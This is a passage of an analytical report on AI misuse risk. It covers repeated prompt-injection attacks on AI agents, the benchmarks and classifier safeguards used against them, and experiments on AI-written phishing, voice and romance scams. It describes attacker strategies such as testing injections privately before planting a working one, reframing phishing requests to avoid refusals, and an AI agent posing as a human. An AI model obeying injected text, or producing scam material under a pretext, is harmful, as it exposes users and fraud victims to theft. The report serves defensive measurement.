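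Feng and colleagues propose reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to break a chosen share of requests. In three combinations that needed 223 to 484 attempts to break 95%, their predictions from 200 attempts were off by 4% to 19%. A developer can convert the number of attempts into a dollar cost and compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. If breaking 95% of requests takes 50,000 attempts per request, and each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, the attacker has to budget $50 per request. That would deter someone who expects to earn $20 from the answer, but not a fraudster who can use it on a thousand people.

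## Tests of AI agents against repeated prompt injection

Prompt injection shows the gap between per-interaction and population-level robustness most directly, because one planted text can reach many agents that share a model and its weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 warns that such a text can compromise any agent that processes it.

An attacker can try different prompt injections until one works, then plant that one where many agents may read it. Published tests mostly measure how hard it is to find a working injection, but the number of victims also depends on how many agents read it.

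### Success within 15 attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs a benchmark that compares models from several developers. The company collects prompt injections from public contests, removes duplicates and keeps those that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the version in use in July 2026, which had 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent works on a realistic task, such as coding or operating a computer, and encounters text meant to make it do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

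Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Other developers' models were much easier to hijack. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust of them, and between 20.0% and 43.9% of the time against OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

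Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. If they did, the comparison would make the Claude models look worse than they are. The choice of attacks can also distort the ranking, because contestants had tailored some of them to particular models. Anthropic warns that this tailoring makes the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro not directly comparable.

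If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the single-attempt rates would predict higher rates within 15 attempts than Gray Swan found.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 attempts, predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The shortfall for Opus 5 is small. Its published rate of 0.2% could have been anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, which gives predictions from 2.2% to 3.7%. Rounding can't explain the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference probably arises because success rates vary between scenarios, as they do between harmful requests.

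As the number of attempts grows, attackers' success rate falls further below what it would be if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of an older Gray Swan test, in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% within ten attempts, which is fairly close to the observed rate, but 99% within 100.

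Models with the same single-attempt attack success rate can also differ over repeated attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic still used in June 2026, the single-attempt rate was 0.1% for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Within 100 attempts, the rates were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%, respectively.

Developers do not always publish results in this form. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave no figures for how attack success grows with persistence. Promptfoo, an outside tester, found that jailbreaks of that model succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue over several turns.

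### From a working text to many victims

Suppose an attacker tries 15 texts on their own account and plants one only if it works. At Opus 5's rate in July, 2% of such attackers would find a working text. If 100,000 agents read that text and it hijacks half of them, the successful attacker gains 50,000 victims. The average across all attackers, including the 98% who find nothing, is 1,000 victims each. Multiplying the single-attempt rate of 0.2% by 100,000 agents would give only 200, which is too low because it assumes attackers plant a text at random rather than discarding the ones that fail.

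The result also depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. By September 2026, Gray Swan had enlarged its benchmark to 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios. Opus 5's attack success rates rose to 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% within 15, more than double the July rates for the same model. Part of the increase may come from a new testing rule that let classifiers pass some requests to an older model, as they do for real users. On the enlarged benchmark, Anthropic reported rates of 0.1% and 1.0% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

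Fable 5.1's result is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the true single-attempt rate could be from about 0.02% to 0.16%. At those rates, a million reads of hostile text would result in about 200 to 1,600 hijacked agents.

### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Anthropic's browser test shows the uneven spread of weaknesses more directly because it gives two rates for each model. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one does. The test has 129 web environments that the models did not see in training. Professional testers created the injections, and each scenario has ten attempts. A program checks whether each injection succeeded.

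Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse and is open to the public. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded. Attackers breached 71 of the 129 scenarios within ten attempts. They would have breached about 125 (97%) if every attempt had independently had a 29.7% chance of success.

| Model (reasoning before it acts) | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios breached, out of 129 | Breaches predicted by independence |
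|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, no safeguards | 5.9% | 19 | 59 |
| Mythos 5, no safeguards | 29.7% | 71 | 125 |
| Mythos 5, safeguards in use in June 2026 | 6.5% | 25 | 63 |
| Opus 5, no safeguards | 3.7% | 11 | 41 |
| Sonnet 5, no safeguards | 0.93% | 9 | 12 |

Attacks on the unprotected Mythos 5 worked a little more than half the time in the 71 breached scenarios and failed in all ten attempts in each of the other 58. The Beta model of varying success rates would fit these two figures with an alpha of about 0.2, and would predict that attackers breach about 72% of scenarios within 100 attempts.

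Almost no agent therefore faces a risk close to the 29.7% average. If 10,000 agents visited a page like one of the vulnerable scenarios, the attacker might hijack more than 5,000 of them, but might hijack none on a page like one of the others. This clustering helps developers who can find what the vulnerable scenarios have in common, because one repair may then fix many of them. It also helps attackers who find out which situations are vulnerable and target only those.

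Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show why the choice between the two rates matters. Attempts against Opus 5 succeeded four times as often as attempts against Sonnet 5, but attackers breached only two more scenarios. Once they had found a vulnerable scenario, their attacks worked about 43% of the time against Opus 5 and 13% against Sonnet 5. An attacker who needs to break into one company and can try ten times has nearly the same chance against either model, but one who plants a text where a million agents will read it would get about four times as many victims if those agents ran on Opus 5.

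The scenario-level rate can also mislead, because it counts a scenario with one successful attack the same as one with 200. In a separate coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, safeguards cut the attempt-level rate for Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic explains that some scenarios went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, a change well within chance. A developer looking only at the scenario count might have concluded that the safeguards made things worse.

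Mythos 5 also did much worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in the browser test, so a newer model isn't always harder to hijack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models in November. Their rates may be higher or lower than Fable 5.1's.

### No breaches in 129 scenarios

Anthropic updated its safeguards in response to the browser results. In a repeat of the test, no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Opus 5 achieved the same result in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

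If attackers could breach a share p of all similar scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of seeing no breach in 129 scenarios would be (1 − p)^129, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%. At 95% confidence, then, the test rules out only rates above about 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same limit. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 1%, a rate that would produce no breaches 27% of the time.

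Dividing 3 by the 1,290 attempts instead would give a limit of 0.23%, which would be too low because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose agents with these safeguards make a million visits to pages that carry an injection, spread over situations like those in the test. At the limit of 2.3%, about 23,000 of those visits would be in vulnerable situations. If attacks there worked a third of the time, as they did in the scenarios that attackers breached under the June safeguards, they would hijack about 7,700 agents. Most pages carry no injection, so reaching 7,700 cases would take far more visits overall. If one visit in 10,000 were to a page with an injection, the total would be ten billion, which a widely used browser agent could eventually make.

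Attackers can search for a vulnerable situation instead of spreading their attempts over typical ones. If 2.3% of situations were vulnerable, an attacker who tried 100 different ones would have a 90% chance of finding at least one, and could then use it on every victim.

The limit of 2.3% is also valid only if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will do. They are a curated set, and Anthropic developed the updated safeguards after seeing how the model failed on them. The repeat test therefore shows that the repair worked on known problems, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards will work on new ones.

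A later test on 110 scenarios provides a partial check. Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. One of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The damage would have been minor, and the attack worked only after a classifier had passed the session to the older Opus 4.8. Still, one breach in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 4.2% of scenarios.

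### Fixed attacks and attackers who practise

Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a model that resists all of them may still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic therefore also publishes results from Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic's results for the two versions differ greatly.

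| Model (reasoning before it acts) | Earlier Shade: attempts, scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts, scenarios | Stronger Shade with probes: attempts, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

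Better attacks raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, with no change to the model. Opus 5 had looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of Shade, but looked less robust against the stronger one.

Probes are classifiers that inspect what an agent reads before the model acts on it. They stopped 80% of the attacks on Opus 5 that would otherwise have succeeded, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. If a planted text reached a million agents, probes that effective would protect four out of five of the agents it would have compromised without them, but they would not stop an attacker who needed only one success and could make 200 attempts.

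When Fable 5.1's classifiers detect a request that looks like dangerous cybersecurity work, they pass it to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to hijack. They passed on about 64% of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. A safeguard against misuse thus made honest users more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

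Those 2,826 failures are also weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The classifiers had already removed the attacks that looked most like hacking, which may have been the ones most likely to work. The test can't show whether Fable 5.1 is just as robust against those attacks.

How much the 90.93% matters for real users depends on how well attackers can practise. Anthropic regards the test as highly permissive because Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. There are good reasons to expect lower rates in practice, since real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up an agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can open an account, run the same product and make all the failed attempts there, so that victims' agents receive only the text that worked. The attacker still won't know a particular company's files and instructions,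 but will know much more about a popular browser agent with standard settings.

The fixed benchmark, by contrast, probably understates how often attacks would succeed. It uses attacks that worked on several models, while a criminal targeting one product's users would tailor attacks to that product. Anthropic acknowledges that models generally do worse when contestants have attacked them directly, and it now leaves such models out of the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates are therefore for models that the contestants had not yet targeted. A determined attacker's success rate is likely to lie between the results of the two kinds of test, which for Opus 5 range from less than 1% to more than 90% of attempts.

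### The same model in different products

Averages over several kinds of agent hide further differences. On the fixed benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it was coding, and never when it used other tools. The earlier version of Shade showed the opposite order, succeeding in 9.26% of attempts in coding and 0.07% (two out of 2,800) in computer use. The scenarios and attacks differed, so neither result shows which use is safer in general, and a developer who had run only one of these tests could easily have protected the wrong product first.

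In computer-use tests, attacks succeeded in 0.18% of attempts when Opus 5 reasoned before acting and in 3.57% when it didn't. Results published in July showed almost no difference, but Gray Swan later discovered that the runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it.

Products also add their own safeguards. Claude Cowork, an agent that can use a browser, always runs probes that check what comes in, and auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both layers independently. The browser tests measured only the combined result, so they do not show how often the same attack would get past each layer, and layers that face the same attacks often fail together. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may have neither layer, in which case the rates without safeguards would be a better guide to its users' risk.

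To estimate harm across all its users, a developer has to multiply each product's hijacking rate by the number of injections its agents encounter. Suppose 900,000 injections reach agents that fall for 0.1% of them, and 100,000 reach agents that fall for 5%. Attackers would hijack 900 of the more robust agents and 5,000 of the weaker ones, so a tenth of the attempts would cause about 85% of the hijackings. Halving the failure rate of the more robust agents would prevent 450 hijackings, while halving that of the weaker agents would prevent 2,500.

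## Experiments on AI-assisted phishing and fraud

Attacks on people are harder to test than attacks on AI agents, because researchers can't defraud people for an experiment. They have instead studied parts of a fraud separately. Some experiments measure how much a model helps someone plan the crime, and others measure how people respond to scam messages.

### How much models help a fraudster

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make an employee transfer money. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and developed the scenarios with law enforcement and policy experts.

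Each task consisted of twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages, from planning the fraud to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. The 1,674 tasks produced 20,088 responses, which an AI judge scored on two six-point scales. On the actionability scale, 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, 3 is a draft that needs work and 4 is material ready to use. The top two levels are for tools that carry out the task themselves. On the information scale, 2 is roughly what a basic web search would find.

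Most responses were of little use to a criminal. On actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues conclude that text-generating models posed relatively minimal risk.

The models gave more help when the requests looked innocent. Each scenario had one set of prompts that stated the criminal aim and another that made the same requests under a pretext, such as preparing a security presentation. The pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information. The effect was largest for identity theft, the most technical of the three crimes. General jailbreak instructions had no measurable effect.

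Safeguards mattered more than the size of the model. Two of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, and had been trained further to remove their safeguards. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses. With innocent-looking prompts, one of them, a small Llama model, averaged 3.26 for actionability, compared with 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the altered models wrote fake backstories for dating profiles, although it also advised the user to be authentic and honest.

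The overall average probably understates what a determined fraudster could get. A fraudster can choose the most helpful model, but more than half of the configurations tested were Claude models with different reasoning settings, and one of those models had the lowest score. The prompts were also fixed, so the testers never rephrased a request after a refusal. On the other hand, the judge may have scored some useless answers too highly, and nobody measured what a person could have found with a search engine.

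Almost no response in the study reached the top two levels, which require a model to build a working tool. This result is the most likely to be out of date, because the newest models tested date from 2025 and models have since become much better at carrying out long tasks on their own.

### How often people click

In a 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues randomly divided 101 people into four groups of about 25 and sent each group a different kind of email. In the control group, which received an ordinary spam email slightly adapted to get past spam filters, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails from the researchers' AI tool, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

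In a group of 25, a rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The trial therefore shows that AI emails did much better than ordinary spam, but not that they matched the experts. The comparison with the experts also favoured the AI, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the tool tailored each email to its recipient.

The recruits had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to research and perhaps more likely to click. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, so some who didn't click may never have seen the email.

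Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. They report that the emails compromised 11% of participants, meaning 12 people clicked a link. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in total, so about 4.5% of emails succeeded. The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether human-written emails would have done better or worse.

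Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models got clicks, while none of the 40 from DeepSeek's model did. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek's emails were less persuasive. If every email had a 4.5% chance of getting a click, 40 emails would still get none about 16% of the time.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial at TU Braunschweig, a German university with 7,741 staff, and reported it in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They started with only email addresses. Their software searched the web for each address, summarised what it found about the person, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. It used open models on the researchers' own hardware and cost about 3 cents per email. For comparison, a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 personalised emails.

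| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, because they divided those clicks by the number of emails sent.)

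The study concludes that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but the groups it compared were not alike. Personalised emails went only to staff with information about them online, while most generic emails went to staff without any. About 600 people with information online were sent a generic email, and roughly 6% of those whose email arrived clicked. Among staff with information online, AI personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8.

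More information about a person did not make the emails work better. Staff with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest. Czybik and colleagues found that emails based on long profiles reused fewer specific details, which may have made them less convincing.

The researcher's emails worked more than twice as well as the AI's, but took far more effort. Each click cost about 29 cents with the AI, while the researcher spent about 29 minutes per click. All staff knew a phishing exercise was coming, so click rates might be higher without that warning.

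### One email or eight months of emails

The story in a phishing email can affect its click rate more than who wrote it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system, who received simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change to vacation policy. A trial therefore can't show whether one model writes better phishing emails than another if the models' emails use different stories.

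Averaged over all the emails, the failure rate was 12.7%. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. If every email had the same independent chance of success, about 64% would have clicked at least once by then. Some people were therefore more prone to clicking than others, but the danger extended well beyond a small careless group. More than 1,700 people clicked in the first month, so an attacker who wanted one foothold in the network would almost certainly have had it by the end of that month.

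The study's main purpose was to test training. Employees in four groups saw a lesson whenever they clicked a phishing link, while a control group saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, which means the training prevented about one click in eight. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. At the company described in *Phishing in Organizations*, employees who were offered a voluntary lesson after falling for a phishing email later clicked slightly more often than those who weren't.

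### Voices and long conversations

Experiments with scam calls have mostly asked people to judge recordings. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) presented scam scenarios to 4,100 US adults as recordings or transcripts. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that the caller's persuasiveness best predicted compliance, whether or not listeners thought the caller was an AI. People who often used AI were no better at recognising AI voices. Teaching people to spot artificial voices may therefore protect them less than teaching them to distrust certain requests.

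People may act differently on a real call than they say they would after hearing a recording. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which studied reactions to personalised workplace emails, stresses that researchers should keep stated intentions separate from behaviour in the field. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), the clips ended before the caller asked for anything. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes live calls by AI bots, but the volunteers had only made-up data to give away.

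In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied a longer deception called romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend someone over weeks or months and then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted by text with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that made typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night.

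On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

This experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship by text for a week, but weaker evidence that it outperforms real scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The AI recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, so the choice of app may explain part of the gap. Another ten people dropped out before the end. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings.

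Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% contacted scam victims and built trust, which is the work the AI did in the experiment. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models, and the researchers found no operation that had automated the whole scam.

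### From messages sent to money lost

A click is an early step in a fraud. The email first has to get past a filter, and after the click the victim has to hand over something valuable. The criminal then has to turn that into money without the bank blocking or recovering it.

Most email trials bypass the filter. In Ho and colleagues' hospital trial, the mail system was set to let the simulated emails through. When that setting failed for two groups of staff, the system quarantined nearly all of the emails sent to them. Czybik and colleagues also bypassed the filter during their trial, but when they tested the university's commercial filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. The results may differ because the AI wrote a different email for each person, while the hospital sent the same text to thousands, but the filters differed too.

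Even a good filter can let many malicious emails through in a large organisation. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. It estimates that a 99.9% success rate could still let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as entering a password or enabling code in an attachment. There is less evidence about how often such actions lead to losses. In a US poll, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a quarter of adults said that scammers had tricked them into giving personal information, and 17% into giving money. Some of the second group may have paid without giving any information, so these figures don't show what share of people who gave information went on to lose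 money.

A bank can still prevent a loss after a victim has fallen for a scam. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial had recently fallen for a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

In the illustrative chain below, a criminal sends 100,000 personalised emails and takes $1,000 from each victim. Three of the shares come from experiments on different groups of people, and the rest are assumptions.

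| Step | Share that continues | Basis | Left after this step | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sends emails | – | Assumption | 100,000 emails | Model developer |
| Email reaches a working address | 96% | Czybik and colleagues | 96,000 emails | Email provider |
| Email gets past the filter | 50% | Assumption | 48,000 emails | Email provider |
| Recipient clicks | 10% | Czybik and colleagues | 4,800 clicks | Model developer, email provider |
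| Recipient enters a password | 73% | *Phishing in Organizations* | 3,504 passwords | Email provider |
| Criminal tries to take money | 5% | Assumption | 175 attempts | Model developer, bank |
| Bank lets the payment through | 60% | Assumption | 105 payments | Bank |
| Bank fails to recover the money | 80% | Assumption | $84,000 lost | Bank |

In this chain, only about 1 click in 46 (2.2%) leads to a payment, close to the marketing figure that Heiding and colleagues used in their cost model.

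A model developer can influence how many emails the criminal sends and how convincing they are. If its safeguards forced the criminal to send generic emails, and the click rate fell from 10% to 6%, losses would fall from $84,000 to about $50,000. Losses would not fall if the criminal switched to an open model, the kind Czybik and colleagues used.

An email provider that blocked 90% of the emails instead of 50% would cut losses to about $17,000. It could also put warnings on emails it suspects but isn't sure enough to block. In *Phishing in Organizations*, warnings reduced dangerous actions by about two thirds, which would cut losses in the example to about $28,000. But the employees who got warnings got them on every simulated email, whereas a provider can only warn about emails it recognises as suspicious.

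If the bank stopped 80% of the payments instead of 40%, losses would also fall to about $28,000. This works whichever model or person wrote the email, although a stricter bank will also delay more legitimate payments. It doesn't help if the criminal wants access to a network instead of money.

Losses are especially sensitive to the assumption that the criminal tries to take money from only 5% of the stolen accounts. If the criminal lacks the staff to try more, that shortage limits losses just as a shortage of money mules does, and the developer's safeguards and the provider's filter would not reduce losses in these examples. If AI took over the staff's work and the criminal could exploit 20% of the accounts, losses would quadruple to about $336,000. The email trials would not detect this change because the click rate would stay at 10%.

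### Why little help can still produce many clicks

Mai and colleagues' low scores are averages over every stage of a crime, while a phishing trial needs a model to do only one task well. If 5.6% of responses are ready to use, a criminal who sends all twelve prompts gets about 0.7 usable answers on average. That would be little help in running an identity theft operation, but if the one usable answer is a convincing email, the criminal can send it to 100,000 people.

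Attackers can also easily make a request for a phishing email look innocent. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" instead avoided most refusals. The text may be identical to honest marketing, and only the sender's intention differs. Long conversations raise the same problem. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting chats through three widely used safety filters, and none flagged any of the chats, because friendly messages look harmless.

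Heiding and Lermen got much more cooperation from models than Mai and colleagues did. They asked six models for scam messages aimed at older people, using several kinds of request. Claude and GPT-5 complied least, but each of the other four complied 70% of the time or more with at least one kind of request. The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Heiding and Lermen asked only for short messages and counted whether the model wrote one, while Mai and colleagues asked about whole crimes and scored how useful each answer was.

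A high click rate is also weak evidence of how much the AI contributed, because people click on emails from human writers too. At TU Braunschweig, the researcher's emails had the highest click rate. AI mainly increased the number of personalised emails an attacker could send. The researcher took nearly 12 hours to produce 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. In the same time, one graphics card could have produced about 930 emails, which would have got about 93 clicks at the AI's lower click rate.

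## What records of fraud and misuse show

Experiments usually measure one stage of a fraud at a time. A record of a real campaign could cover every stage, but only if it includes failed attempts. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) obtained such a record by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam for its operators.

### One spam campaign from start to finish

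Storm's operators sent instructions to the infected computers through relay machines. Kanich and colleagues ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam that passed through, so anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website. This let them count the emails and the responses. Their largest count covers 26 days of spam for an online pharmacy.

| Stage | Number | Share of all emails |
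|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Emails that a mail server accepted | about 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

More than 99.99999% of the attempts failed. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,732, or about $8 per million emails. Hiring someone to send a million emails reportedly cost just under $80, so at that price this campaign would have cost over $25,000.

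Storm's operators kept sending the spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect the operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, in which case their main cost was paying perhaps two or three programmers. The eight relays handled only about 1.5% of the network. If the whole network had sent pharmacy spam all year at the same rate, sales would have come to about $3.5 million, of which the spammers might have kept half.

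If the programmers cost $300,000 a year, the operators would have broken even at one purchase per 72 million emails, so they would still have made a profit if a new filter had prevented 80% of the purchases.

Two other Storm campaigns used spam to try to get people to install the software that would add their computers to the network. About 1 email in 229,000 succeeded, and Kanich and colleagues estimate that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day. Each new computer could then send more spam, so each success allowed more attempts.

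Detection was fast but did not stop the network. A widely used blacklist included 81% of the infected computers that reported on their deliveries. Of those, most were listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. But many mail providers seemed to ignore such lists, and a steady supply of newly infected computers could replace the blocked ones.

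The purchase rate is uncertain, because chance could easily have produced 20 or 40 purchases instead of 28. Kanich and colleagues also warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. Of the emails that mail servers accepted, about 1 in 7,900 led to a visit. In the TU Braunschweig trial, which bypassed the spam filter, people clicked on about 1 in 24 of the generic emails written by a person. The two sets of emails were very different, but the gap shows how inaccurate a forecast could be if it applied an experiment's click rate to every email a spammer sends.

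### What victims report

Most fraud records start with a victim's complaint, so they leave out nearly all failed attempts. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Those losses are 27% higher than the $12.5 billion the FTC first published for 2024. The FTC puts the increase at about 25%, possibly because it has revised the 2024 total. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, gives that total as $12.8 billion.

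The number of reports rose by only about 15%, so the average loss per report also grew. An FTC official attributed part of the increase to more people losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. If 10,000 more people each lost $100,000, their losses would add $1 billion to the total, nearly a third of the increase. Total losses can therefore rise sharply even if scammers deceive only slightly more people.

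In 2024, 38% of the people who reported a fraud to the FTC said they had lost money, up from 27% in 2023. This share doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because people who delete a scam message rarely report it. It could rise because scams work better or because people who lost nothing stop reporting.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints about internet crime, including crimes against businesses. In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it also counted complaints related to AI, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million.

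| Type of crime | Complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 23,159 | 2.7% | $0.9 billion | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 1.2% | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

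The FBI classes a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, which can lead it to overcount or undercount scams that used AI. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI even if the scammers never used it, and someone who received a convincing email may not know that a model wrote it.

The differences between crimes may therefore partly reflect what victims can notice. Investment scammers use fake videos of celebrities, which people may later recognise as AI. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, and the victim often sees only ordinary text. This may be why only 0.5% of those complaints mention AI, even though a model can easily write such emails.

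The FBI concludes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI may be involved, because complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of the $8.6 billion in losses. But the same figures would result if most investment scammers did not use AI.

Complaints that mention AI had an average loss of about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles the loss from a scam, because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, is much more common among the complaints that mention AI. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22%.

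### What a survey finds

A survey can include victims who never reported the scam. Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026). About 6% said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, which would be about 15 million people nationwide. Gallup multiplied the estimated number of victims by their average loss of $4,371 to estimate total losses of $68 billion, more than four times the FTC's figure.

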